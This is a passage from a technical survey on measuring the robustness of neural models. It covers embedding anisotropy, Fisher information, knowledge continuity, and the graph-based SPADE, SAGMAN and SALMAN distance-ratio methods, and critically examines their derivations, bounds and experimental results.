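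The most direct evidence on whether such distances reflect meaning comes from *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026). Parupudi applied 19 similarity measures to the vectors of 19 text encoders and checked how well each measure agreed with the labels in seven datasets of sentence pairs, which record, for example, how similar two sentences are or whether one paraphrases the other. Cosine similarity had an average rank correlation with the labels of 0.324 in the nine encoders where a single coordinate held more than 1% of the variance, and 0.602 in the other ten.

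GPT-2, one of the models in the SALMAN experiments, was the worst case. One of its 768 coordinates held 41% of the variance, and two random sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.996. Euclidean distance did slightly worse than cosine in the affected encoders. Comparing the rank order of the coordinates instead of their values raised the correlation by 0.053. Removing the ten most dominant directions raised the correlation for cosine to 0.417, whereas removing ten random directions made little difference. In the unaffected encoders, removing the top directions lowered the correlation by 0.014, because those directions contained useful information. An analyst should therefore check the variance before removing any directions.

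These results are for pooled hidden states and may not carry over exactly to SALMAN's attention outputs. But they show that vectors from a language model not trained to measure similarity can be a weak guide to meaning, even after repairs.

Individual coordinates can take extreme values. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) describes activations 1,000 to 10,000 times larger than is typical for their layer. Suppose two vectors differ by 1 in each of 767 ordinary coordinates and by 5%, or about 50, in one more coordinate whose value is about 1,000. That coordinate contributes 77% of the squared Euclidean distance but only 6% of the Manhattan distance, which adds up absolute differences without squaring them.

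According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the hidden vector of a token with a massive activation stays nearly the same from one input to the next and through later layers. This can make pooled vectors depend on text length. If such a vector has norm 1,000, then in a plain average over tokens it contributes a component of norm 20 for a text of 50 tokens and 10 for a text of 100. The two texts would then be at least several units apart merely because one is longer.

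The choice of layer matters because a dominant dimension can be stronger in some layers than in others. In the speech model wav2vec2, *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) finds it especially pronounced in layers 22 and 23. If the output layer has such a dimension and the input layer does not, the two distances in the ratio measure different things.

### Concentration of distances

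Even without dominant dimensions, distances become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose the coordinates are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. The squared distance between two random points is then a sum of $d$ independent terms, so its average grows in proportion to $d$ but its standard deviation only in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. The standard deviation of the distance itself is about $1/\sqrt{2d}$ of its average, which is about 50% in two dimensions, 2.6% in 768 and 1.1% in 4,096.

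If nearly all input distances are equal, the distance ratio ranks pairs almost entirely by output distance and no longer gives a useful comparison of input and output distances.

Real vectors usually vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates, so their distances concentrate less. GPT-2's vectors, for instance, effectively use about two dimensions by Parupudi's measure. But the greater variation in distances is not an improvement if those two directions have little to do with meaning.

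### The Fisher information metric

One way to avoid choosing among scores, hidden layers and formulas is to measure how much the model's predicted probabilities change. A standard measure of the difference between two distributions $p$ and $q$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_k p_k \log(p_k/q_k)$. For a small perturbation $\delta$ of an input $x$,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p(\cdot|x+\delta)\big) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F(x)\,\delta,$$

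where $F(x)$ is the Fisher information matrix:

$$F(x) = \sum_k p_k\, \nabla_x \log p_k\, (\nabla_x \log p_k)^\top.$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$ given $x$. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix, its spectral norm $\|F(x)\|_2$, gives the sensitivity in the worst direction. If the output distance is the square root of twice the KL divergence, then $\sqrt{\|F(x)\|_2}$ is the largest distance ratio for very small perturbations of $x$.

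Suppose a model gives two classes scores of $5x$ and $-5x$ for an input $x$. The scores change at the same rate everywhere, so with Euclidean distance between scores, the ratio of output distance to input distance is about 7.1 for every pair of inputs. The Fisher information is $100\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the first class's probability. It is 25 at $x = 0$, where the classes are tied, and 0.0045 at $x = 1$, where the model is almost certain. Fisher information is therefore highest near the boundary between classes, where a small change in the input is most likely to reverse the answer.

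In *Geometry matters*, Datta, Kumar and colleagues (2020) used the largest eigenvalue to find fragile texts. For one film review with an eigenvalue of 4.38, the model's prediction changed from positive to negative after a single word substitution. For another, with an eigenvalue of 0.0008, the prediction stayed negative even when they replaced "worst" with "best" and "poorly" with "brilliantly". They treated the second review as an easy example, but the substitutions reversed much of its meaning, so the unchanged prediction could equally mean that the model is too invariant.

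#### The spectral norm as a robustness score

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, proposed the average spectral norm over a dataset as a robustness score that needs no attack. They bound it using the Jacobian $J(x)$ of the class scores:

$$\|F(x)\|_2 \le 2 \max_k p_k(1-p_k)\, \|J(x)\|_2^2.$$

The paper's main theorem omits the factor of 2, although the proof includes it. The example with scores $5x$ and $-5x$ shows that the factor is necessary. At $x = 0$, the norm is 25 and $\|J\|_2^2$ is 50, so the upper bound is 25 with the factor. Without it, the bound would be 12.5, which is smaller than the norm.

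They ranked four image classifiers theoretically by replacing $\|J\|_2$ with the product of the layers' norms. From least to most robust, the order was DenseNet121, VGG16, ResNet18 and the vision transformer ViT-B-16. They then measured the score on CIFAR-10, using 500 images per experiment, and compared it with the success rates of two attacks, Carlini and Wagner's and PGD. PGD takes repeated gradient steps while limiting the change to each pixel.

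| Network | Average Fisher norm | Carlini–Wagner success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 54.6% | 94.8% |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 23.0% | 89.2% |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 39.4% | 97.0% |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 14.3% | 56.0% |

VGG16 was the most robust network by every measure, contrary to the theoretical ranking. The rank correlation between the Fisher norm and attack success works out at 0.8 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 0.4 for PGD, but four networks are too few to establish either figure. Zhang and colleagues report correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 across individual images, but these are between the reciprocal of the Fisher norm and a robustness measure based on the Lipschitz constant, not attack success.

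Other results are less favourable. Training ResNet18 to resist Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced the norm by 66% and that attack's success by 68%. But PGD still succeeded on 87% of images, so relying on the lower norm would have been misleading. Across datasets, ResNet18 had its highest norm on medical images, at 5.95, compared with 1.11 on ImageNet. Yet Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on only 37% of the medical images but 95% of the ImageNet ones.

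Part of the explanation may be that the Fisher norm depends on confidence. In the two-class example, it is 19.7 at $x = 0.1$. Multiplying both scores by 1,000 doesn't change any answer or move the boundary, which is still 0.1 away, but the norm at $x = 0.1$ falls to almost zero. An overconfident model can therefore look stable even at inputs close to the decision boundary.

The method is also slow, taking almost three times as long as Carlini and Wagner's attack for ResNet18. A version that uses only the model's outputs was faster for that network, but it relies on random directions, which rarely line up with the steepest one. Its estimate for the medical images was about 1,000 times lower than the estimate from gradients.

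Finally, the Fisher metric defines only the output distance, so the size of $\delta$ is still a distance in pixels or embedding vectors. The output distance also depends on the probability distribution assumed for the output. Feather and colleagues apply Fisher information to hidden layers by imagining Gaussian noise added to them. The matrix then becomes $J^\top J$, which describes the ordinary Euclidean distance ratio for small perturbations.

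### Knowledge continuity

Sun and colleagues take a different approach and replace the output distance with a change in loss. Let $h_k(x)$ be the vector for input $x$ at layer $k$, $d_k$ a distance between such vectors, and $\mathrm{loss}(x,y)$ the model's loss on $x$ when the correct label is $y$. The volatility of a labelled example $(x, y)$ is the average

$$\sigma_k(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|\mathrm{loss}(x,y) - \mathrm{loss}(x',y')|}{d_k\big(h_k(x),\, h_k(x')\big)}\right]$$

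over other examples $(x', y')$ from the data. A model is $\varepsilon$-knowledge continuous at layer $k$ if its average volatility is below $\varepsilon$.

Comparing losses rather than outputs avoids penalising expansions that the task requires. If a model correctly classifies a cat and a similar-looking dog with equal confidence, the two losses are equal and the pair adds nothing to the volatility, however far apart the outputs are. But the method needs labels, and equal losses can also mean that the model is equally wrong about both inputs.

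#### The guarantee

The guarantee concerns examples near a chosen set $A$ in the hidden layer. Call an example atypical if its loss differs from that of a random example by more than $\eta$ on average. When the distances in the layer have no upper limit, the probability that an example within $\delta$ of $A$ is atypical is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\delta}{\eta\,(1 - P(A))},$$

where $P(A)$ is the share of the data in $A$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.5$, $\eta = 1$ and $P(A) = 0.5$, the bound is 10%. With $\varepsilon = 1$ it is 100%, which guarantees nothing.

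The bound covers natural examples, not texts that an attacker constructs. The distance $\delta$ is measured in the hidden layer, so it doesn't translate directly into a number of changed words. To turn the bound into a guarantee about inputs, Sun and colleagues need an input distance and Lipschitz constants for the preceding layers, which brings back the problems they set out to avoid.

The definition also leaves the choice of hidden distance open. Sun and colleagues prove that a sufficiently accurate model satisfies the definition for any $\varepsilon$ if every two different inputs are treated as exactly 1 apart. Increasing that constant distance pushes the volatility towards zero without changing the model. They regard such distances as unreasonable, but the definition allows them. Doubling every hidden vector similarly halves the volatility, even if the next layer undoes the doubling.

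#### Experimental results

Sun and colleagues tested whether volatility predicts the success of TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms until the model changes its answer. They used a range of language models that classify IMDB film reviews. The average volatility over all layers explained 35% of the variance in the attack's success rate, and adding model size and family raised this to 48%. This is moderate evidence for using volatility to compare whole models, but they did not test whether the most volatile individual reviews are the easiest to attack. The relationship also varied by layer, and TextFooler mainly exploited the middle and final layers.

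They then added volatility to the training objective. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 47.9% to 75.1% for BERT, from 63.9% to 87.8% for GPT-2 and from 53.9% to 89.3% for T5, another language model. Accuracy on unaltered reviews rose slightly for all three. The benefit was much smaller on ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to mislead models about whether one text follows from another. Eight of the nine changes on ANLI were below five percentage points, and one was a small decline. Lower volatility went with much greater resistance to synonym swaps but little improvement on questions that were hard for other reasons.

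## Computing distance ratios on nearest-neighbour graphs

Even with well-chosen vectors, a straight line between two samples can cross a region that contains no data. SPADE, SAGMAN and SALMAN therefore measure both input and output distances on graphs whose edges join similar samples. This gives a quickly computed upper bound on the distance ratio for every pair of samples, but the bound does not describe how the model behaves between samples.

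### Distance along the data

Suppose 100 samples lie 0.1 apart along a C-shaped curve. The two ends of the curve are 0.3 apart in a straight line but 9.9 apart along the curve. *Bi-Lipschitz Autoencoder With Injectivity Guarantee* (2026) describes the same effect in the Swiss Roll, a standard test set whose points lie on a rolled-up sheet. If a strip of the sheet is missing, points on opposite sides of the gap are close in a straight line but far apart along the sheet.

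SPADE assumes that a model's inputs and outputs both lie near surfaces called manifolds. Nobody has a formula for the surface on which photographs of cats lie, for example, so the analyst approximates each surface with a nearest-neighbour graph, which has one node per sample and an edge from each sample to its $k$ closest samples. The graph must be connected, because two samples with no path between them have no finite distance.

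The shortest-path distance between two nodes is the length of the shortest route along edges. *LDLE* (2021), which presents a method for flattening curved data, joins each sample to its five nearest neighbours, gives each edge its Euclidean length and finds the shortest routes with Dijkstra's algorithm. For the C-shaped curve, the distance between the ends is about 9.9 when the number of neighbours, $k$, is small, but a larger $k$ could add an edge across the gap and shorten the route.

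Graph distance is reasonable when inputs vary only along the data, but it hides a model's weakness to perturbations that jump across gaps. Suppose the data form a C whose ends are 9.9 apart along the curve and 0.3 apart in a straight line. If a model's outputs for the two ends are 9.9 apart, the ratio of output distance to input distance is 1 along the curve and 33 in a straight line. An attacker who can jump the gap can change the output by 9.9 by moving the input only 0.3.

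### The Laplacian and effective resistance

Finding the shortest paths between all pairs in a large sample is slow, so Cheng and colleagues chose effective resistance for SPADE. If every edge is a 1-ohm resistor and one amp of current enters the network at node $p$ and leaves at node $q$, the effective resistance between the two nodes is the voltage difference between them.

An edge with weight $w$ acts as a resistor of $1/w$ ohms. Resistances along a single route add up, while parallel routes lower the total. If every edge has weight 1, the ends of the path 1-2-3 are 2 ohms apart. Opposite corners of a square are also two steps apart, but two 2-ohm routes connect them, so their effective resistance is 1 ohm. With these weights, effective resistance equals the number of steps when there is only one route and is smaller otherwise.

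We can write this as a linear system using the graph Laplacian $L$, which is the diagonal matrix of node degrees minus the matrix of edge weights. If $x$ lists the voltage at each node, $Lx$ lists the current that must enter at each node to maintain those voltages. Let $e_{pq}$ be the vector with 1 in position $p$, −1 in position $q$ and zeros elsewhere. To find the voltages, we solve $Lx = e_{pq}$.

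The Laplacian has no ordinary inverse, because raising every voltage by the same amount leaves the currents unchanged. Its Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse $L^+$ selects the solution whose voltages sum to zero, which gives

$$d(p,q) = e_{pq}^\top L^+ e_{pq}.$$

For a small connected graph with $n$ nodes, the pseudoinverse can be computed as $(L + J/n)^{-1} - J/n$, where $J$ is a matrix of ones. *Effective Resistance and Graph Neural Network Reliability in Tissue-Specific Interactomes* (2026) uses this formula to check resistances calculated from eigenvectors.

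### SPADE's ratio and its upper bound

SPADE builds one graph from the input vectors and another from the output vectors, using the same samples as nodes in both. Every edge has weight 1. If $L_X$ and $L_Y$ are the two Laplacians, the distance ratio is

$$\gamma(p,q) = \frac{e_{pq}^\top L_Y^+ e_{pq}}{e_{pq}^\top L_X^+ e_{pq}}.$$

Cheng and colleagues avoid searching all pairs by proving that no ratio exceeds the largest eigenvalue of $L_Y^+L_X$, which they call the model's SPADE score:

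$$\max_{p \neq q}\gamma(p,q) \le \lambda_{\max}(L_Y^+L_X).$$

The entries of $e_{pq}$ sum to zero. If we maximise $\frac{v^\top L_Y^+ v}{v^\top L_X^+ v}$ over all non-zero vectors $v$ whose entries sum to zero, the result is therefore at least as large as the maximum over the vectors $e_{pq}$.

Since the input graph is connected, every such $v$ equals $L_X^{1/2}w$ for some $w$ whose entries also sum to zero. Substituting this turns the fraction into

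$$\frac{w^\top L_X^{1/2} L_Y^+ L_X^{1/2} w}{w^\top w}.$$

Its maximum is the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric matrix $L_X^{1/2} L_Y^+ L_X^{1/2}$. Moving a factor from one end of a matrix product to the other does not change the non-zero eigenvalues, so this is also the largest eigenvalue of $L_Y^+L_X$.

The same eigenvalue is the maximum of $x^\top L_X x / x^\top L_Y x$ over all ways of giving each sample a number. This fraction is large when neighbours in the input graph get very different numbers and neighbours in the output graph get similar ones. For example, if six edges connect a group of samples to the rest in the input graph but one does in the output graph, giving each sample in the group 1 and every other sample 0 makes the fraction 6, so the SPADE score is at least 6.

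The calculation needs only two graphs on the same nodes, so other researchers have applied it in other settings. *Mitigating the Impact of Noisy Edges on Graph-Based Algorithms* (2024) compares data before and after a spectral embedding, which gives samples new coordinates for clustering. *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks* (2026) uses a network's neurons, rather than samples, as the nodes.

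### A square that becomes a path

Suppose the input graph of four samples is the square 1-2-3-4-1 and the output graph is the path 1-2-3-4, so the model has separated samples 1 and 4. If each edge is a 1-ohm resistor, the square connects these two samples through a 1-ohm edge in parallel with a 3-ohm route, and the resistance between them is $1 \times 3/(1+3) = 0.75$ ohms. In the path, the resistance between them is 3 ohms.

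| Pairs | Resistance in the square | Resistance in the path | Distance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 1 and 3, 2 and 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.75 | 3 | 4 |

The two Laplacians are

$$L_X = \begin{pmatrix} 2&-1&0&-1\\-1&2&-1&0\\0&-1&2&-1\\-1&0&-1&2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L_Y = \begin{pmatrix} 1&-1&0&0\\-1&2&-1&0\\0&-1&2&-1\\0&0&-1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

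They differ only by the edge between 1 and 4, so $L_X = L_Y + e_{14}e_{14}^\top$. On vectors whose entries sum to zero, $L_Y^+L_X$ therefore acts as

$$I + L_Y^+ e_{14}e_{14}^\top.$$

This leaves a vector unchanged if its first and last entries are equal, which gives two eigenvalues of 1. The remaining eigenvector is $L_Y^+e_{14} = (1.5, 0.5, -0.5, -1.5)$. Its eigenvalue is 4, which is 1 plus the resistance of 3 between the ends of the path. The bound is exact here because it equals the largest ratio.

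The largest eigenvalue is an upper bound on the largest distance ratio, but the two are not always equal. If the input graph is the path and the output graph is the square, the eigenvalues are 1, 1 and 0.25, so the bound is 1, but the largest ratio is 0.75. The gap can be much wider. If every pair among 100 samples has an edge in the input graph and the output graph is a single line, the largest ratio is 4,950, but the largest eigenvalue is about 101,000.

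### What the bound covers

Cheng and colleagues describe the SPADE score as an upper bound on the best Lipschitz constant "under the manifold setting". On a finite set of samples, that constant is the largest ratio of output distance to input distance over all pairs of samples. The theorem bounds this ratio for resistance distances in the two graphs, but not the model's Lipschitz constant over all the inputs it could receive.

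For example, a function might return its input unchanged except for a narrow spike between two samples. The input and output graphs are then identical, so the SPADE score is 1 no matter how steep the spike is.

Even without a hidden spike, the score can be far below the ordinary Lipschitz constant. The function $1000x$ preserves the order of all distances between samples, so its input and output graphs are also identical and its score is also 1, but its Lipschitz constant in ordinary distance is 1,000. An analyst therefore cannot use the SPADE score in a robustness guarantee that requires a true Lipschitz bound.

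Ignoring edge lengths also has advantages, since the score does not depend on the output's units and an edge between near-duplicates counts the same as any other. SAGMAN and SALMAN instead weight each edge by one over the squared distance between its vectors, so the units affect the score and edges between near-duplicates count more than others. If a rounding error gives two near-duplicates an ordinary distance ratio of 100, and their direct edges carry nearly all the current in both graphs, their resistance ratio is about 100², or 10,000.

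The bound also applies only to effective resistance. Suppose the output graph is a ring of six samples, and the input graph is the same ring plus an edge between two opposite samples. The shortest path between those two samples is one step in the input graph and three in the output graph, a ratio of 3. The SPADE score is only 2.5. As in the square, it equals 1 plus the resistance between the two samples in the ring, which is 1.5 here.

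An appendix to the SPADE paper also treats the score as a limit on collapse, stating that if the score is $\kappa$, all ratios lie between $1/\kappa$ and $\kappa$. The path that becomes a square is a counterexample. Its score is 1, so the model should preserve every distance, but the ratio for samples 1 and 4 is 0.25. A valid lower limit requires a second eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}(L_X^+L_Y)$. Cheng and colleagues prove in the SALMAN paper that no ratio is below its reciprocal.

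### From pairs to a fragility score for each sample

The SPADE score describes the whole sample, so finding the fragile inputs takes another step. Let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_r$ be the $r$ largest eigenvalues of $L_Y^+L_X$ and $v_1, \dots, v_r$ their eigenvectors, each with one entry per sample. SPADE gives every edge in the input graph the score

$$s(p,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \lambda_i \big(v_i(p) - v_i(q)\big)^2.$$

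A sample's fragility score is the average score of the edges to its neighbours. Take the square that becomes a path, and use only the leading eigenvector $(1.5, 0.5, -0.5, -1.5)$. Its entries differ by 3 across the edge between samples 1 and 4 and by 1 across each of the other edges. Edge scores are proportional to the square of this difference, so the edge between 1 and 4 scores nine times as high as the others. Samples 1 and 4 then have fragility scores five times as high as samples 2 and 3.

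Cheng and colleagues justify this score by linking it to the cube of the distance ratio. Let $u_i$ be the eigenvectors of $L_XL_Y^+$, which has the same eigenvalues, scaled so that $u_i^\top L_X^+ u_i = 1$ and $u_i^\top L_X^+ u_j = 0$ for different $i$ and $j$. It follows that $u_i^\top L_Y^+ u_i = \lambda_i$. Writing $e_{pq}$ as $\sum_i \alpha_i u_i$ turns the ratio into a weighted average of eigenvalues:

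$$\gamma(p,q) = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i^2 \lambda_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i^2}.$$

The two sets of eigenvectors are related by $v_i = \beta_i L_Y^+ u_i$, where $\beta_i$ depends on how the analyst scales $v_i$. Substituting this into the edge score gives

$$s(p,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \alpha_i^2 \beta_i^2 \lambda_i^3.$$

If the edge aligns with a single eigenvector $u_k$ among the first $r$, only $\alpha_k$ is non-zero. The ratio is then $\lambda_k$, and the score is $\alpha_k^2\beta_k^2\gamma^3$. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the score is proportional to $\gamma^3$.

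The factors $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ are not constants, however. For an aligned edge, $\alpha_k^2$ is the input distance $d_X(p,q)$, which varies from edge to edge. The scaling of the eigenvectors can even change the exponent:

| Scaling of the eigenvectors | Score of an aligned edge | Score of the edge between 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta_i = 1$ | $d_X\,\gamma^3$ | 48 |
| $v_i^\top L_Y v_i = 1$ | $d_X\,\gamma^2$ | 12 |
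| $v_i^\top L_X v_i = 1$ | $d_X\,\gamma$ | 3 |

The second scaling is a common convention for this kind of eigenvalue problem, and it gives the square of the ratio, not the cube. With the third scaling, the score of an aligned edge is its output distance.

Few edges are aligned, because each eigenvector can match at most one edge exactly. A graph that joins each of $N$ samples to its ten nearest neighbours has at least $5N$ edges but only $N-1$ relevant eigenvectors, and the score uses just the first few. In the square, the edge between 1 and 4 is perfectly aligned, but the edge between 1 and 2 is not. The cubes of their ratios differ by a factor of 27, while their edge scores differ by a factor of 9. The ranking is still correct here, but the derivation does not guarantee this in other cases.

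### The derivation of SALMAN's two-sided score

SALMAN's fragility score averages $\gamma^3 + \gamma^{-3}$ over a sample's neighbours. Cheng and colleagues claim that this sum can also be computed from eigenvectors. They add SPADE's edge score to a corresponding score that uses the largest eigenvalues of $L_X^+L_Y$, which are the reciprocals of the smallest eigenvalues of $L_Y^+L_X$.

Their proof derives $\gamma^3$ for an edge aligned with an eigenvector at the expanding end, and $\gamma^{-3}$ for an edge aligned with one at the collapsing end. A single edge cannot align with both, because the eigenvectors at the two ends are orthogonal in the sense used in the derivation. An edge aligned with the expanding end has a collapse score of zero rather than $\gamma^{-3}$. If an edge is aligned with an eigenvector in the middle, both scores are zero, although $\gamma^3 + \gamma^{-3}$ is never less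 than 2.

The missing term is often small. At a ratio of 4, $\gamma^3$ is 64 and $\gamma^{-3}$ is about 0.016. The two scores also have different multipliers, which is a bigger problem. Swapping the graphs in SPADE's derivation while keeping the same scaling multiplies the collapse score by the output distance instead of the input distance. An edge aligned with the collapsing end then scores $d_Y\gamma^{-3}$, which equals $d_X\gamma^{-2}$. The eigenvector sum is therefore not proportional to SALMAN's formula, even for perfectly aligned edges.

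The fragility score is still valid as a definition. An analyst can compute the resistance between each pair of neighbours in both graphs and put the ratios directly into the formula. The set of neighbours should include those from the output graph, since two distant inputs with similar outputs may have an edge only there.

### SAGMAN's dimension reduction

A graph neural network's input is already a graph, but Cheng and colleagues found that using it directly did not separate stable nodes from unstable ones. Their method, SAGMAN, replaces it with a new graph based on the nodes' features and their positions in the original graph.

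It gets the positions from the original graph's Laplacian. If $\sigma_i$ are the non-zero eigenvalues and $g_i$ the eigenvectors, scaled to length one, effective resistance is

$$d(p,q) = \sum_i \frac{\big(g_i(p) - g_i(q)\big)^2}{\sigma_i}.$$

The resistance between two nodes is the squared straight-line distance between two points whose coordinates are the entries of $g_i/\sqrt{\sigma_i}$. SAGMAN keeps only the coordinates with the smallest eigenvalues. The omitted terms are never negative, so the shortened sum cannot overestimate the resistance.

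Cheng and colleagues tested the approximation on 100 random pairs of nodes from Cora, a citation network of 2,485 papers. Its correlation with the exact resistances was 0.69 with 20 coordinates, 0.82 with 50, 0.87 with 100 and 0.99 with 500. They use 50 coordinates in most of their experiments, so the positions preserve the general pattern of distances but not every detail.

SAGMAN then joins the positions to the features, builds a nearest-neighbour graph from the combined vectors and prunes it. Each paper in Cora has 1,433 features, so the relative scale of features and positions determines how much the original links affect the new graph. SAGMAN builds the output graph in the same way from the network's class probabilities.

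The last step of SAGMAN's published algorithm does not match the text's definition of the score. The algorithm solves $L_Yv = \lambda L_Xv$, whose largest eigenvalues correspond to collapse, whereas the text uses the largest eigenvalues of $L_Y^+L_X$, which correspond to expansion. The algorithm also runs the neural network on the newly built graph rather than the graph the network would normally receive.

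### Edge pruning

SAGMAN and SALMAN both prune their nearest-neighbour graphs. In one test of SAGMAN without this step, the supposedly stable and unstable nodes responded equally to an attack. For each edge, the methods multiply its weight $w$ by the effective resistance between its ends:

$$\rho_{pq} = w_{pq}\, d(p,q).$$

This number is 1 if removing the edge would split the graph, and close to 0 if many other routes connect the same two samples. It is 0.75 for each edge of the unit square. The methods remove edges with low numbers because they contribute little to the graph's connectivity.

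Cheng and colleagues derive this rule from a statistical objective that rewards well-connected graphs and penalises heavy edges between distant samples. The objective's derivative shows that an edge's weight should rise if $\rho_{pq}$ is above $1/m$ and fall if it is below, where $m$ is the number of coordinates in each vector. BERT's vectors have 768 coordinates, so the threshold is about 0.0013. In a connected graph of $N$ samples, the values of $\rho$ sum to $N-1$, so with 30 neighbours per sample they average at least about 0.033. An edge with an average $\rho$ should therefore become heavier. The derivative does not show that deleting edges maximises the objective, and the pruning is better understood as a way to simplify the graph.

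Computing every resistance exactly would defeat the purpose, so the methods approximate them in three steps:

1. Multiply a random vector repeatedly by the graph's adjacency matrix, and use the resulting vectors in place of exact eigenvectors to estimate each edge's resistance.
2. Merge samples connected by low-resistance edges into clusters, keeping track of the accumulated resistance so that no cluster becomes too wide.
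3. Keep the edges between clusters and remove the less important ones inside them.

Cheng and colleagues measured the damage from pruning by comparing resistances before and after in three networks with known links: the citation networks Cora and Citeseer, and PolBlogs, a network of political blogs. A higher setting prunes more edges, and their experiments on text used settings 2 and 3.

| Network | Setting | Edges kept | Correlation with original resistances | Relative error |
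|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2 | 80% | 0.90 | 35% |
| Cora | 3 | 75% | 0.86 | 52% |
| Citeseer | 2 | 80% | 0.95 | 25% |
| Citeseer | 3 | 76% | 0.92 | 37% |
| PolBlogs | 2 | 68% | 0.96 | 32% |
| PolBlogs | 3 | 53% | 0.91 | 68% |

At setting 4, PolBlogs kept 37% of its edges and the relative error reached 143%. Cheng and colleagues consider the errors acceptable for many uses because the correlations remain above 0.8. But SALMAN cubes its ratios, which magnifies errors. If pruning raises a pair's output distance by 35% and leaves its input distance unchanged, the cubed ratio becomes about 2.5 times its correct value. The errors cancel in the ratio only if pruning changes both distances by the same factor.

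The test results may also not carry over to text. Cora has about two edges per paper, whereas a graph that joins each text to its 30 nearest neighbours has at least 15 edges per text before pruning. Such a graph has many more alternative routes, so removing a fifth of its edges could do less harm, but tests on citation networks cannot show whether it does.

### Computing cost

Storing a full pseudoinverse for 393,000 samples would take about 1.2 terabytes at eight bytes per number. The methods instead store only the graph's edges and solve systems of equations that involve the Laplacian. Finding approximate nearest neighbours for $N$ samples takes time roughly proportional to $N \log N$, and fast solvers for the Laplacian systems take time nearly proportional to the number of edges.

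SPADE can find its largest eigenvalue by power iteration, which starts with a random vector and repeatedly applies $L_Y^+L_X$ to it. For MNIST digits with ten neighbours per sample, this took 5.9 seconds and gave an eigenvalue of 98.38, while a standard solver took 9.2 seconds and gave 98.64. For CIFAR-10 photographs, power iteration took 2.7 seconds instead of 12. It underestimated the eigenvalue in all four tests, but never by more than 0.42%. The estimate is accurate enough for comparing models, but because it can fall slightly below the true eigenvalue, it is no longer a guaranteed upper bound.

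SALMAN takes longer because it also has to run every text through a language model. The following times include that step, building the graphs and computing the ratios:

| Dataset | Texts | Total time | Time per 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | about 2,500 | 12 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| SST-2 | about 67,000 | 642 seconds | 9.6 seconds |
| QNLI | about 105,000 | 736 seconds | 7.0 seconds |
| MNLI | about 393,000 | 6,060 seconds | 15.4 seconds |

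MNLI has 3.7 times as many texts as QNLI but took 8.2 times as long. If running time grew in proportion to $N\log N$, MNLI would have taken about 4.2 times as long. Differences in text length could explain some of the excess, so these totals don't settle whether the running time is nearly linear. The MNLI run took an hour and 41 minutes, which is practical, especially as the analyst can reuse the ranking for several tests of the same model.

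## When graph distances stop being informative

The graph methods can rank hundreds of thousands of texts in under two hours, but their distances can become uninformative on large samples. In a large, well-connected graph, the effective resistance between two nodes depends almost entirely on how many edges each node has. It is then a poor measure of how far apart the two samples are, and the ratio of their output and input resistances is a poor measure of how the model changed that distance.

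### The inverse-degree theorem

As von Luxburg, Radl and Hein (2011) proved in *Hitting and commute times in large graphs are often misleading*, the resistance between nodes $u$ and $v$ with degrees $d_u$ and $d_v$ approaches the sum of their inverse degrees:

$$R(u,v) \approx \frac{1}{d_u} + \frac{1}{d_v}.$$

A current that enters an unweighted graph at $u$ leaves $u$ through $d_u$ parallel 1-ohm edges, with a combined resistance of $1/d_u$. It then spreads over so many routes that the rest of the graph adds almost no resistance until the current reaches the $d_v$ edges into $v$, which add $1/d_v$.

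The same result follows from random walks, because resistance is proportional to the expected number of steps a random walker takes to get from $u$ to $v$ and back. In a large graph, the walker wanders for so long before reaching $v$ that the starting point no longer matters, and the expected number of steps to reach $v$ depends on how many edges $v$ has.

Von Luxburg and colleagues call the limit "completely meaningless as a distance on a graph". Under it, every node has the same nearest neighbour, the node with the most edges. Even strong clusters can disappear. In one of their examples, a random graph has two equal groups, with edges far more common within groups than between them. The resistances eventually stop reflecting the groups as long as the number of between-group edges per node keeps growing, however slowly.

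For nearest-neighbour graphs, the theorem has three main conditions:

- The samples come at random from a connected region that has no very narrow neck and no almost empty parts.
- The two nodes are at least a few neighbour-distances apart.
- The number of neighbours $k$ grows faster than the logarithm of the number of samples $n$.

In more than three dimensions, the error in $k$ times the resistance is then at most a constant divided by $k$. Von Luxburg and colleagues found in simulations that about 1,000 nodes are often enough to bring resistances very close to the limit, and that the effect is stronger when the data have more dimensions.

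### What is left of the distance ratio

If both graphs are in this regime, the distance ratio of samples $p$ and $q$ reduces to

$$\gamma(p,q) \approx \frac{1/d'_p + 1/d'_q}{1/d_p + 1/d_q},$$

where $d$ is a sample's degree in the input graph and $d'$ its degree in the output graph. Suppose both samples have degree 10 before the model, and degrees 10 and 40 after it. The input distance is $1/10 + 1/10 = 0.2$, the output distance is $1/10 + 1/40 = 0.125$, and the ratio is 0.625. This looks like a mild collapse. But the ratio would be the same whether the model had moved the two samples closer together or further apart. It fell only because $q$ became popular: with $k = 10$, a degree of 40 means that 30 samples outside $q$'s own ten nearest neighbours count $q$ among theirs.

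Even this difference fades as the sample grows if $k$ becomes a vanishing share of it. The theorem then implies that $k$ times the resistance approaches 2 for every distant pair. If an analyst uses the same $k$ for both graphs, the ratio for all such pairs approaches 1, whatever the model does.

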